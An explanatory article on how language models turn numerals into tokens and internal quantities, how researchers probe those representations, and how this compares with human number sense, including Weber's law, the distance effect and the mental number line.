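# How language models represent quantities, and how far to trust their numerical judgment

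## What happens to a number inside a language model

A large language model is a program that continues text by repeatedly estimating which piece should come next, based on the text so far, and adding it. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people ask them about doses, laboratory values, prices and odds. Most of the models have no separate component for numbers, so they process a numeral (the written form of a number, such as 580, 5.8 × 10² or "five hundred and eighty") the same way as any other word. During that processing, the model has to recover the quantity, which is the amount the numeral stands for.

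A dose of 1,200 mg exceeds a limit of 1 g by 200 mg, because 1 g is 1,000 mg. The limit is a cut-off value, a number at which a decision changes. A pharmacist would hardly notice the steps in this comparison, but a language model goes through many, and an error can enter at each.

### From text to answer

A language model receives text as tokens rather than characters. A program called the tokenizer cuts the text into these pieces, each of which the model reads or writes as one unit. Each family of models has its own rules for where to cut. According to *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5's tokenizer splits a run of digits into groups of three from the left and leaves any remaining one or two digits as a last group. It therefore splits 1200 into "120" and "0", but 1,200 into "1", "," and "200".

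For each token, the model looks up an embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) that is the same wherever the token occurs. In Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, the list has 4,096 entries. The embedding for "200" is the same in "1,200 mg" as in "200 pages", so it contains no information about the thousand before it or the milligrams after it in the first phrase.

The model's layers supply that context. A layer is one round of processing, and the vector that the model holds at one position in the text after a given layer is called a hidden state. Each layer updates it by addition:

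new hidden state = old hidden state + attention output + feed-forward output

Attention moves information between positions. At the position of "mg", for example, it can bring in information from the positions of "1" and "200". Feed-forward layers then transform the result at each position separately, using the same calculation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, describes the hidden state as a running sum of the embedding and everything the layers have added so far. In the usual design, attention looks only backwards, so the position of "200" never receives information from the unit that follows it. The model can therefore combine the amount with its unit at "mg" at the earliest, and can compare the amount with the limit only once both have appeared in the text.

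None of the literature cited here traces how a model answers the dose question itself, but there is a good trace of addition. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) followed sums of two numbers below 100 through GPT-J, an open model from 2021 with 28 layers. GPT-J gets 80.5 per cent of these sums right. A small set of attention heads (the parallel units that make up attention), mostly in layers 9 to 14, carried the two numbers to the last position in the text. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 built the sum there, and layers 19 to 27 turned it into the token for the answer. Twenty of the model's 448 heads accounted for 84 per cent of the combined effect of all the heads.

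The model uses its last hidden state to assign a probability to every token that could come next. It writes one, appends it to the text and runs again for the following token. The number or comparison it writes is its stated answer. Much of that answer can be present in the hidden states before the first digit appears. *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) recovered the order of magnitude of the coming number from the hidden states in more than 90 per cent of cases. The exact number was harder to recover, perhaps because it is partly determined as the model writes each token.

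### Tools for looking inside

That reading came from a probe, a small classifier or regression that a researcher trains to read one property from a model's hidden states without changing the model. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, fitted a linear regression to predict the logarithm of each number from the hidden state at the last token of its numeral. In Mistral-7B, a small open model from 2023, the probe's median relative error at the best layer was 2.3 per cent on artificial test questions and 19 per cent on numerals in scientific papers.

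Relative error is the size of an error divided by the correct value, so a reading of 1,100 for 1,200 is off by 100/1,200, or 8.3 per cent. Yuchi and colleagues instead compute it from the ratio of the two numbers, so that a reading of half the true value has the same error as a reading of double. The two methods give similar results when errors are small. On their measure, a reading with a 19 per cent error can put 1,200 mg at about 1,008 mg, barely over the limit, and half of the readings from scientific papers had larger errors than that. Such readings are accurate enough to tell milligrams from kilograms, but too coarse for many cut-off values.

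Comparing distances between hidden states requires no training. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, put 26 numbers between 1 and 1,000 into the same five sentences, averaged the hidden states for each number, and measured the distance between the averages for all 325 pairs. If distance depended on the difference between two numbers, 10 and 20 would be as far apart as 90 and 100, whereas if it depended on their ratio, 10 and 20 would be as far apart as 500 and 1,000. Ratios fit much better. In Llama-3-8B, the rank correlation with the measured distances was 0.93 to 0.96 at the best layers, compared with 0.51 to 0.69 for differences.

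Unlike these two methods, a causal intervention alters the model's computation. The researcher changes a hidden state and checks whether the output changes. Suppose the researcher runs a model on "12 + 30" and saves the hidden state at "12", then runs it on "45 + 30" and overwrites the hidden state at "45" with the saved one. If the answer moves from 75 towards 42, the later layers must be using what was stored at that position. Kantamneni and Tegmark ran this test on 100 pairs of sums at a time and measured how much the swap raised the model's score for the answer to the first sum. They used tests of this kind to work out what different layers do in GPT-J.

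### Why a successful probe does not prove use

Even if a probe can extract "larger than 1,000" from a hidden state, the model may not be able to, so an intervention is still needed to check. The inference from the probe to the model can fail in at least three ways.

A probe can predict a property accurately even if the model doesn't use that property. The information may be left over from earlier processing, with no later layer using it. The probe may also be detecting something that is only correlated with the property. Longer numerals usually stand for larger quantities, so a probe that in effect counts digits will seem to judge size fairly well. Or the probe may have too many adjustable weights for the amount of data. Cacioli's probe had 4,096 weights and only 26 numbers to fit. It fitted them perfectly at every layer, but this is almost no evidence that the model encodes the property,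 because a regression of that size could fit 26 arbitrary values about as well. The usual safeguard, which Barez and colleagues recommend, is a control task, in which researchers train the same probe on random labels and count only how much better it does on the real ones.

A model may not use the information about a number's size that a probe can read from its hidden state. Cacioli tested this by asking Llama-3-8B for the larger of two amounts written in different forms, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight", and pushing the hidden state along the probe's direction for size. At layer 5, where the ordering of numbers was still modest, the push shifted the probability of an answer by 2.8 percentage points, about four times as much as a push in a random direction. At layer 23, where the ordering was strongest, the push had only 1.2 times the effect of a random one. At least along this direction,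 the layer with the strongest ordering was not the one the comparison depended on.

An intervention that changes a model's answer is good evidence that the model uses the information, though the effect at layer 5 was small. An unchanged answer is only weak evidence against use, because the model may hold the same information in several places or use it in a form that a push in one straight direction does not reach. A failed probe is also inconclusive, because the property may be present in a form the probe cannot read.

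Yuchi and colleagues asked seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable values set in training) which of two numerals was larger when one of them was in scientific notation. Probes on the hidden states picked the larger numeral in 94 to 99 per cent of pairs, while the models' stated answers were right in 50 to 70 per cent, where guessing gives 50. The probes had been trained on 8,000 labelled pairs, whereas the models had seen one worked example. The result shows that the information is available in the hidden states, but not whether the models used it and failed to express it or never used it. The title draws the natural conclusion that models know more than they can say, but the paper lists among its limitations that probing reveals "representation, not usage".

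### Calculation, sense of size, judgment

A correct answer about the dose can require quite different abilities. One is exact calculation, which is needed to convert 1 g to 1,000 mg and find an excess of 200 mg. Another is an approximate sense of size, which is enough to see that 1,200 mg is close to 1 g and far from 10 g. A third is judgment of what the quantity means for a decision. Arithmetic can't determine whether the limit applies to a single dose or a whole day, or whether exceeding it by a fifth is trivial or an emergency for this drug and this patient.

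A model can get the size of an answer about right but make an arithmetic error, or do flawless arithmetic on the wrong problem. One wrong digit in the middle of a twenty-digit sum makes the answer wrong, though the relative error may be less than a billionth, too small to notice from the size of the answer. *TPS-CalcBench* (2026), a set of engineering problems about heat shields for hypersonic vehicles, includes a test that isolates the second kind of failure. The model writes out its solution and a Python interpreter carries out every arithmetic step, so any remaining errors must come from a wrong formula or from reasoning about the wrong physical conditions.

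*Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026) tests large commercial models on representing a numeral's value and on executing a procedure on it. Every model did better at representation, by about 19 percentage points on numbers of ordinary length and 27 on longer ones. Ni's grouping differs slightly from the one used here, since it counts format conversion and digit counting as representation. On elementary tasks with bare numerals, Gemini 3 at its lowest reasoning setting scored 92.5 per cent and GPT-5.4 scored 76.6. The order reversed on school-level word problems, where Gemini 3 scored 26.4 per cent and GPT-5.4 scored 96.8. Such a low score on problems of this level suggests that something besides numeracy, perhaps the form of the answers, played a part. Still, Ni concludes that picking out the relevant quantities in a text is a separate ability. A high score on bare arithmetic did not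 guarantee it, and judging a dose takes more than solving a word problem.

### At once, in writing, or with a calculator

The same model can give quite different answers to the same question depending on whether it writes out its reasoning first. When it answers immediately, it has to convert the units, compare the quantities and choose "yes" or "no" with only one pass through its layers for each token of the answer. If it first writes "1 g = 1,000 mg", those tokens become part of its input, and attention can retrieve the converted limit as easily as anything in the question.

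More reasoning greatly improves accuracy on long tasks but can reduce it on easy ones. Ni ran Gemini 3 on the elementary tasks at its lowest and highest reasoning settings. With numbers longer than the usual range, the highest setting raised accuracy from 63.4 to 85.0 per cent. Within the usual range, it lowered accuracy from 92.5 to 86.4 per cent and used about 21 times as many tokens.

Comparisons between direct answers and written reasoning are less secure than they look, because a model told to answer immediately may reason in writing first. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) asked 29 open models for only the final answer, without working. On two sets of mathematics problems, the models still wrote more than 16 tokens in 43 per cent of cases, and roughly two thirds of these longer replies contained a step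 of reasoning. To prevent this, the researchers wrote the opening of the answer for the model and cut it off a few words later. They also tested Qwen4-Max, a commercial model from Alibaba, on competition mathematics with its reasoning mode off. Written reasoning added 2.7 percentage points over answers they had only asked to be short, but 16.0 over answers they had forced to be short. Only 4 of the 20 published comparisons they examined had constrained the direct answer. Flagship models from three leading developers no longer accept requests with reasoning switched off, so it is important to check how testers obtained any figure for how well a current model answers "directly".

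When a model can use a calculator or run code, it writes an expression, another program evaluates it, and the model receives the result as text. This nearly eliminates calculation errors. Bie and colleagues had models from 2024 and 2025 add pairs of numbers up to 100 digits long. Six models without code, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, became markedly less accurate as the numbers grew, while Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution stayed accurate. Its remaining mistakes came from not calling the tool or from miscopying the result.

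Code cannot, however, correct a quantity that the model misread before writing the expression. Suppose the model is checking whether a dose of 1,200 mg exceeds a limit of 1 g, but it drops the units and tests whether 1,200 is greater than 1. The program returns "true", which is correct for this dose. It would also return "true" for a dose of 800 mg, which is under the limit.

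## How people represent and compare quantities

The distinction between exact calculation and an approximate sense of size comes from research on people and animals. Someone who glances at two bowls of cherries can usually tell which holds more without counting. Infants and many other animals make similar judgments, and in people these depend on the intraparietal sulcus, a fold towards the back of the brain. Children take years to learn exact numbers. They have to master the count words, then the digits, and then the rule that a digit's value depends on its position, before they can reliably tell 100 from 101.

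In 1992 the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene proposed that adults hold numbers in three formats: strings of digits, number words, and a magnitude, meaning a rough sense of how large the quantity is. In his triple code model, people use digits for written calculation, words for counting and for memorised facts such as the times tables, and magnitude for comparing and estimating. They can translate between any two formats. A reader can say "48" aloud by going straight from digits to words, but needs the magnitude to notice that 48 is nearly 50.

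### Weber's law

Approximate judgments become less precise as quantities grow, and they do so in a regular way. Weber's law, named after the nineteenth-century physiologist Ernst Heinrich Weber, is usually written

ΔS/S = k

where S is a quantity, ΔS is the smallest difference from it that a person can just detect, and k is a constant, the Weber fraction. Someone with k = 0.20 can just tell 10 dots from 12, because 2/10 = 0.20. With 100 dots, two more make a relative difference of only 0.02, far too little to notice. It takes 20 more, so the nearest number this person can tell from 100 is 120.

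The same person could only just tell 1,000 from 1,200. With only this rough sense of size, people could barely distinguish a dose of 1,200 mg from a limit of 1 g. Experimenters usually set the threshold for telling two quantities apart at a fixed success rate, such as 75 per cent correct, but people still do somewhat better than chance on smaller differences.

### Comparing two digits

Educated adults almost never misjudge which of two digits is larger, so their errors reveal little about whether Weber's law applies to written numerals. Moyer and Landauer (1967), in *Time required for Judgements of Numerical Inequality*, therefore measured how long the decision takes. They showed adults two digits side by side and asked them to pick the larger as quickly as possible.

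People compared two digits faster, and made fewer errors, when the digits were further apart. Psychologists call this the distance effect, and it is what one would expect if people compared digits in much the same way as they compare the lengths of two lines. If they had memorised the answer for every pair, there would be no obvious reason for the distance to matter. If they had counted the steps from one digit to the other, distant pairs would have taken longer.

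The differences are small but easy to reproduce. In *Semantic Congruity Effects in Comparative Judgments of Magnitudes of Digits*, Banks, Fujii and Kayra-Stuart (1976) analysed the response times of 13 students. The students took an average of 589 milliseconds to compare digits one apart and 556 to compare digits two apart. The experiment also shows the size effect, in which digits the same distance apart take longer to compare when they are larger. When choosing the larger digit, the students took 548 milliseconds for 1 and 2 but 616 for 7 and 8.

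Both effects follow if the time depends on the ratio of the two numbers. Moyer and Landauer fitted their results with a formula that the psychologist Alan Welford had proposed for physical quantities, in which the time rises with

log(L / (L − S))

where L is the larger number and S the smaller. With natural logarithms, this comes to 0.12 for 1 and 9, 0.69 for 1 and 2, and 2.20 for 8 and 9. Multiplying both numbers by ten changes nothing, so the formula gives the same value for 10 and 12 as for 100 and 120. This is the ratio effect, and it has the same form as Weber's law. In *Determinants of reaction time for digit inequality judgments* (1973), Moyer and Landauer reanalysed data that another psychologist, John Parkman, had presented against them, and found that the formula fitted those too.

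Parkman proposed that people count up from zero until they reach the smaller digit and then choose the other one. That would explain the size effect. It would also produce a distance effect indirectly, because among the digits 1 to 9 the smaller digit of a pair is lower on average when the two are further apart. It averages 4.5 for pairs one apart and 3.5 for pairs three apart. But if people identified digits by counting up, they would take longer to name an 8 than a 2, and they don't.

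Banks and colleagues suggested a more serious alternative, in which people first label each digit roughly as "large" or "small", using a dividing point that shifts from trial to trial. If the labels differ, people can answer immediately, and otherwise they need a finer comparison. Distant digits are more likely to fall on opposite sides of the dividing point, so people compare them faster. This account also explains why the wording of the question matters. For 8 and 9, the students took 578 milliseconds to pick the larger digit but 654 to pick the smaller, a difference more than twice the average effect of moving the digits one step further apart. The distance effect is therefore good evidence that people use size when they compare digits, but weaker evidence that they read it off a continuous scale.

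### Is the mental number line logarithmic?

Most psychologists do assume such a scale, the mental number line. Dehaene (2007) describes it mathematically: each time a person meets a quantity, it evokes a slightly different internal value, drawn from a bell curve. Two quantities are hard to tell apart when their curves overlap. The dispute is about how the curves are spaced and how wide they are. Cohen and Quinlan (2016), in *How numbers mean*, set out the main options, which in simplified form are:

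| Account | Internal value for quantity n | Spread of the noise |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | log(n) + noise | s, the same for every quantity |
| Linear with growing noise | n + noise | n × s |
| Linear with constant noise | n + noise | s, the same for every quantity |

On a logarithmic line, 10 and 12 are log(1.2) apart, and so are 100 and 120. On a linear line where noise grows in proportion to the quantity, the distance increases from 2 to 20, but the noise also increases tenfold. Both accounts therefore lead to Weber's law, so it is hard to choose between them by asking people which of two quantities is larger. If the noise on a linear line were constant, 8 and 9 would be as easy to compare as 1 and 2, and the size effect would have to come from another stage, perhaps reading the digits.

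The best-known evidence for a logarithmic line comes from the Mundurucu, an Indigenous people of the Brazilian Amazon whose language has few number words. In *Log or Linear?*, Dehaene, Izard and colleagues (2008) tested 33 Mundurucu adults and children, most of whom had little or no schooling. A screen showed a line with one dot at its left end and ten dots at its right. Participants saw sets of dots, or heard tones or number words, and pointed to where each belonged on the line. The two practice trials covered only the end points, so nobody had shown them where to put the numbers in between. On average they placed 3 or 4 in the middle. The midpoint of a logarithmic line from 1 to 10 is √(1 × 10), or about 3.2, while that of an evenly spaced line is 5.5.

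Schooling changed this, but not for every format. The Mundurucu with the most education spaced Portuguese number words evenly but still placed dots and Mundurucu number words logarithmically. American adults in the same study also spaced numerals evenly, but compressed the upper end of the scale when placing sets of 10 to 100 dots. Western children go through a similar change. In kindergarten they may put 10 near the middle of a line from 0 to 100, and their placement usually becomes even between first and fourth grade, or later for lines that run to 1,000. The researchers suspect that measuring with a fixed unit and practising addition and subtraction teach children that neighbouring numbers are always the same distance apart, but they had no direct evidence.

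Jessica Cantlon and colleagues objected that the Mundurucu might have a linear mental number line with noise that grows with the size of the number. Participants could be placing each number by how similar it seemed to the two ends of the line, and similarity depends on ratios. In *Response to Comment on "Log or Linear?"* (2009), Dehaene and colleagues replied that this did not explain the effect of schooling: why educated Mundurucu would use a linear sense of number for Portuguese words but not for dots.

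They also described a better test, based on the shape of the noise. If the line is logarithmic, repeated estimates of one quantity should form a symmetrical bell curve when plotted on a logarithmic axis, and a curve with a long tail of high estimates on an ordinary one. If the line is linear, the ordinary plot should be symmetrical. According to the reply, all the results available by then supported the logarithmic account, including measurements from the brains of monkeys and people.

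Those brain measurements concerned numbers of objects, but some evidence from written digits points the other way. Cohen and Quinlan simulated each account and compared the output with people's response times and errors on pairs of digits. No account fitted well at first. When they added repeated, error-prone sampling of the digits, linear spacing with constant noise fitted best.

Reading errors plausibly also contribute, because digits that are close in value tend to look alike. On a digital clock, 5 shares most of its segments with 6 but only one with 1. In an earlier experiment, Cohen asked people whether a digit was a 5. Similarity of shape predicted their response times almost perfectly, and numerical distance added nothing to the prediction. This shows that an apparent distance effect may partly be an effect of shape. It can't show that size is irrelevant when people compare digits,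 because the task didn't require them to judge size.

It is also uncertain how directly people's placement of numbers on a line reveals an internal scale. *Money counts* (2025) notes the objection that people may use a strategy, such as judging each number as a proportion of the whole line. *More linear than log?* (2022) reports mixed results for preschool children, and mentions that adults of another Indigenous people, the Yupno, placed numbers only at the two ends of the line. The evidence for a logarithmic scale is fairly strong for dots and other quantities that people perceive directly. The question is still open for numerals, and schooled adults can evidently use an even scale when a task calls for one.

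### Efficient coding

Efficient coding is one theory of why people have a compressed scale. It starts from the fact that a brain can distinguish only a limited number of internal states. Suppose it has ten states for the quantities from 1 to 1,024. If all ten were equally wide, each would cover about 102 numbers, and 3 would be indistinguishable from 90. Equal widths would be reasonable if large numbers came up as often as small ones. But if each number n comes up with a frequency proportional to 1/n, about two thirds of all encounters fall into the lowest state, and the other nine are seldom used.

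The system gains the most information per encounter if it uses all ten states equally often. If each number n appears with frequency proportional to 1/n, the share of encounters with numbers between a and b is proportional to log(b/a). States with equal shares must therefore cover equal ratios: 1 to 2, 2 to 4, 4 to 8, and so on up to 512 to 1,024. This logarithmic scale also produces Weber's law, since states near 5 and near 500 are equally wide relative to the numbers they cover.

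Small numbers are more common than large ones, at least in writing. Cacioli counted about six million whole numbers between 1 and 1,000 in 500,000 web documents and found that their frequency fell roughly as 1/n^0.77. A number ten times as large therefore appeared about a sixth as often, where 1/n would give a tenth. Cacioli treats this as close enough for the theory to apply. Repeating the calculation with the measured exponent gives a scale that is strongly compressed, but noticeably less so than a logarithmic one. The number halfway along the scale from 1 to 1,000 is about 110, compared with 32 on a logarithmic scale and 500 on an even one.

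Web text is also a poor record of the quantities that children count or animals encounter. The theory explains why a compressed scale would be useful, but not how people came to have one. In their Mundurucu paper, Dehaene and colleagues suggest that evolution may have favoured a logarithmic code because it covers several orders of magnitude compactly. The argument about frequencies does not depend on neurons, however, and Cacioli offers it as a possible explanation for the ratio-based distances between hidden states in Llama-3-8B.

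### Digits as well as quantities

When people compare two-digit numbers, they might convert each whole numeral into a quantity on a mental number line, or they might compare the digits. To test this, Dehaene, Dupoux and Mehler (1990), in *Is Numerical Comparison Digital?*, asked 35 French adults whether numbers from 11 to 99 were larger or smaller than 55. Outside the fifties, the tens digit is enough to answer, so people who compared digits from left to right should take equally long to judge 71 and 79.

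When people compared two-digit numbers with 55, their response times fell fairly smoothly as the distance from 55 grew, and the units digit affected those times even when the tens digit was enough to give the answer. Errors rose from 0.2 per cent for the most distant numbers to 6.8 per cent for numbers in the fifties. The researchers thought it more likely that people convert the whole numeral to a quantity before comparing it. But response time jumped by 84 milliseconds between 49 and 50, while the steps between nearby numbers averaged about 13. This fits their explanation less well, because a scale containing only quantities should not change abruptly where the tens digit does.

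In *Decade breaks in the mental number line?*, Nuerk and colleagues (2001) found a clearer sign that people process digits separately. They had German speakers choose the larger of two numbers, with pairs such as 52 and 67 or 47 and 62. Both pairs differ by 15, but in 47 and 62 the larger number has the smaller units digit, so comparing the units suggests the wrong answer. People did worse on pairs like this, even though the researchers had matched the two kinds of pair for distance and size. Representing each numeral as a single quantity can't explain this result, because both kinds of pair would then be equally hard.

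The unit-decade compatibility effect, as psychologists call it, slows people only slightly. In *Cognitive control in number processing*, people took 917 milliseconds on compatible pairs and 942 on incompatible ones. The effect is nevertheless well established. In *Two-Digit Number Processing Is Decomposed and Not Analog*, Sumalvico and Nuerk (2026) combined 63 studies and found a large average effect (η² = 0.37, where η² is the share of variation an effect accounts for), although its strength varied widely between experiments.

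The title of that analysis claims more than the effect establishes. People can process digits separately and still combine them into the right quantity. *Parallel and serial processes in number-to-quantity conversion* (2020) describes experiments in which researchers tracked participants' fingers as they pointed to the positions of two-digit numbers on a line. Throughout the movement, the tens digit influenced the finger ten times as strongly as the units digit, matching their place values.

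Longer numerals seem to encourage reading from left to right. According to *Length is not all that matters*, people comparing four- and six-digit numbers take longer the further right the first differing digit is, and their eyes tend to stop once they have found it. Its eye-tracking experiment found no compatibility effect in four-digit numbers, but Artemenko, Giannouli and Nuerk (2024) found one in an online experiment with 195 German-speaking adults, reported in *Age-related effects in magnitude and place-value processing*. The results may differ because some people take in several digits at once while others read them one by one.

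A number's leftmost digit can distort how people judge its size. In *Number line estimation and standardized test performance* (2020), Williams, Paul and colleagues had 227 students mark numbers on a line from 0 to 1,000. The numbers 798 and 802 belong at almost the same spot, but the students placed 802 too far to the right of 798, and made the same error at other hundreds boundaries. Earlier experiments found this left-digit effect in children and adults for pairs such as 599 and 602, but not for pairs such as 448 and 451, which share a first digit. The size of the effect was unrelated to the students' scores on the mathematics part of the SAT, the American college admissions test, so it doesn't seem to be a sign of weak mathematics.

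Left digits also affect decisions about money. Lacetera, Pope and Sydnor (2012), in *Heuristic Thinking and Limited Attention in the Car Market*, analysed more than 22 million wholesale used-car sales and found that prices dropped abruptly at each multiple of 10,000 miles. The drops were about $150 to $200, according to a National Bureau of Economic Research summary, *Limited Attention in the Car Market*. A car hardly wears between 79,990 and 80,010 miles, and buyers could see the exact mileage, so they or the customers they planned to sell to must have been giving too much weight to the first digit.

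People who compare decimals by their written form can get the wrong answer. Many children who are comfortable with whole numbers judge 0.125 to be larger than 0.3, because 125 is larger than 3 or because 0.125 has more digits. Mathematics teachers call this the "longer is larger" error, and language models have made similar mistakes. Other children learn that hundredths are smaller than tenths and conclude that a longer decimal must be smaller, so they judge 0.4 to be larger than 0.725.

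Neither error shows up on every question. A child who believes that longer decimals are larger will get 0.725 against 0.4 right, and also 0.62 against 0.35, where the lengths are equal. The mistake shows only when the longer decimal is smaller. If the longer decimal is larger in half of a test's unequal-length pairs and smaller in the other half, a child with either rule would score 50 per cent on those pairs, the same as a child who guesses, although every wrong answer could be predicted from the rule.

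## How numerals are split into tokens

A language model may receive the "125" in 0.125 as a single token, depending on rules that its developer fixed before training. In that case its input does not separate the digits, whereas even a child who mistakenly judges 0.125 to be larger than 0.3 sees each one.

### Frequency, single digits or groups of three

Early tokenizers had no special rule for numbers. Byte-pair encoding (BPE), the most common way to build a tokenizer, starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the pair of neighbouring pieces that occurs most often in a sample of text, until the vocabulary reaches a set size. Common numerals become single tokens, while rarer ones stay in pieces. *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) points out that in GPT-3's tokenizer, a number such as 710 can have its own token while 711 does not. *Right to Left Integer Tokenization*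 (2024) describes a vocabulary with single tokens for the years 1930 to 2020. A model then has to learn the same arithmetic over again for many irregular ways of splitting numbers.

Most developers now split every run of digits by a fixed rule before merging begins. Some make each digit a token, so ten tokens cover all numbers. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), which documents a model built for Korean, gives consistency as the reason, since no number breaks into arbitrary pieces. Others allow groups of up to three digits. This takes 1,110 tokens (10 + 100 + 1,000, counting strings such as 007), but 1234567 then needs three tokens instead of seven, so text with many numbers takes less compute to process.

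The groups can start from either end. From the left, 1234567 becomes 123|456|7, and from the right it becomes 1|234|567, with breaks where the commas would go. GPT and Llama tokenizers group from the left because their pattern matches the first three digits it reaches. Grouping from the right requires finding the end of the number first. Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026), in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, grouped from the right for an open model with 400 billion parameters. Their first version took minutes to process a single document if it contained very long strings of digits, so they changed it to handle at most 510 digits at a time.

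The table combines developers' documentation with reports from other researchers, including *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu, 2026) and *1,729 vs. १७२९* (Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026).

| Scheme | Models | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency-based | GPT-3, GPT-J, Claude 2.1 | Singh and Strouse |
| One token per digit | PaLM, Llama 1 and 2, Mistral | Singh and Strouse |
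| One token per digit | Qwen | Dutulescu and colleagues |
| One token per digit | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reddy and colleagues |
| One token per digit | Solar Open | *Solar Open Technical Report* |
| Up to three, from the left | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | Singh and Strouse |
| Up to three, from the left | GPT-5 | Bie and colleagues |
| Up to three, from the right | Trinity Large | Sirovatka and colleagues |

Llama 3 also groups up to three digits from the left. Anthropic does not publish the tokenizer for its current Claude models, and a rumour once circulated that it grouped digits from the right. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reconstructs the tokenizer's rules from its behaviour and finds that it groups up to three digits from the left, as GPT-4o's does.

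A rule of this kind sets only the maximum number of digits in a token. *TokEval* (2026) reports that tokenizers built with UnigramLM, an alternative to BPE, contained no multi-digit tokens, even when the rule allowed three digits.

### Place value and the direction of grouping

Split from the left, 1234567 stands for

123 × 10⁴ + 456 × 10 + 7

and split from the right, for

1 × 10⁶ + 234 × 10³ + 567

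When a number is split into groups of three digits from the left, each group's place value depends on the length of the whole number. Adding an 8 to the end of 1234567 leaves "123" and "456" as the first two groups but makes each worth ten times as much. In a number with n digits, the first group counts for 10ⁿ⁻³ times its face value. When a number is split from the right, the last group always counts units, the one before it thousands, and the one before that millions. The model still has to work out how many groups there are, and it can't do this at the position of the first group because attention doesn't reach later tokens. But the three digits of a full group are always hundreds, tens and units of the group's place value.

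Dietz and Klakow (2025), in *IGC*, ran into this problem when they built a calculator module into Llama 3.1 8B. The module had serious difficulty extracting digits from the model's hidden states when they aligned numbers by the units digit, as people do on paper, but worked well once they aligned them by the leading digit.

The place values matter most when two numbers differ in length, as in 1234567 + 89012 = 1323579. Splitting from the right gives 1|234|567 and 89|012, so the model can add group by group: 567 + 012 = 579, then 234 + 89 = 323, with the 1 left over. Splitting from the left gives 123|456|7 and 890|12, and the answer becomes 132|357|9. To get the middle token, 357, the model has to add 456 to 901, whose digits come from the end of "890" and the start of "12", and then carry 1 into the first token.

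Adding numbers of equal length can cause trouble too, because the answer may be a digit longer. In 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536, the two numbers split from the left into 830|208|0 and 352|945|6, which line up with each other but not with the answer, 118|315|36.

### Commas and the wrong fourth digit

Singh and Strouse tested whether this matters in practice. OpenAI's interface accepted only text, so they couldn't choose the tokens directly. Instead, they used commas, which always became separate tokens, so a number written as 8,302,080 was grouped from the right. They gave the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 eight worked examples and then two numbers of seven to nine digits to add. Across 90 such sums, commas raised accuracy from 75.6 to 97.8 per cent for GPT-3.5 and from 84.4 to 98.9 per cent for GPT-4.

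Spaces, full stops, dollar signs and hash signs worked about as well as commas in the same places, even though few people write 8#302#080, so familiarity probably doesn't explain why commas helped. Extra computation from the added tokens probably doesn't explain it either, because separators that kept the left-hand groups added as many tokens and didn't help.

The errors followed a regular pattern. In a larger set of 1,300 sums, GPT-3.5 did nearly as well without commas as with them when the answer had as many digits as one of the numbers added. When the answer had more digits than both, accuracy without commas fell to 8.25 per cent. In nearly all the wrong answers, the first three digits were right and the fourth, which begins the second token, was wrong. The number of carries made no visible difference. Singh and Strouse suspect that the model follows a systematic procedure that goes wrong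 when the tokens don't line up, because a model that estimated sums by their resemblance to sums in its training data would be unlikely to fail so consistently at one digit.

When the worked examples led GPT-3.5 to copy out the sum with commas before answering, it did almost as well as when the question already had commas. The model could evidently identify the digits in its tokens, but it didn't regroup them within a single pass through its layers.

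Commas raised accuracy by 22 percentage points in GPT-3.5 and 14.5 in GPT-4. The gain was smaller still in GPT-4's June 2023 version, then grew again in GPT-4 Turbo, which the researchers presume was a smaller model. They conclude that larger models are better at overcoming an awkward split, though OpenAI had not published the models' sizes.

With open models, researchers can change how numbers are split into tokens without adding anything to the text. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Broken Tokens?* for 1,000 additions and subtractions of ten-digit numbers. Llama-3.1-8B was trained on numbers split from the left, but splitting them from the right raised its accuracy from 36.5 to 70.2 per cent without retraining.

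Ten digits may be a favourable length for this test. Hugging Face's *From Digits to Decisions* made the same change to Llama 3 8B and varied the number of digits. Average accuracy on addition rose from 69.9 to 79.1 per cent. Splitting from the right had no advantage at lengths that are multiples of three, where both directions produce the same groups in the numbers being added. It did better when the numbers were one digit longer, and ten is one more than nine. The paper found no significant difference for subtraction, multiplication or division.

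### Training models with different tokenizers

Changing how a trained model's numerals are split shows how well it handles the new split, but not which scheme is best for training. To compare schemes for training, Hugging Face trained models of about 1.45 billion parameters from scratch on the same mixture of text, code and mathematics. The table gives their percentage accuracy on simple arithmetic.

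| Digits | Frequency-based | Three, from the left | Three, from the right | Single digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 | 72 | 75 | 76 |
| 2 | 37 | 43 | 46 | 44 |
| 3 | 6 | 7 | 11 | 26 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 18 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 14 |

The model with single-digit tokens did much better than the others on problems with numbers of three or more digits, although no model did well on them. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because a larger vocabulary uses more parameters and the researchers removed layers to compensate. The two models with three-digit tokens are the most closely matched, and the one that splits numerals from the right did slightly but consistently better. The choice of tokenizer mattered less on word problems.

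*Number Cookbook* (2024) also found that single-digit tokens worked best, on numbers both like and unlike those in training. Larger models narrowed the gap for two- and three-digit tokens but did not reverse it. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) offers a reason. To answer 347 + 231, a model with three-digit tokens must produce 578 in one step, while a model with single-digit tokens can produce the 5 first and the other digits in later steps.

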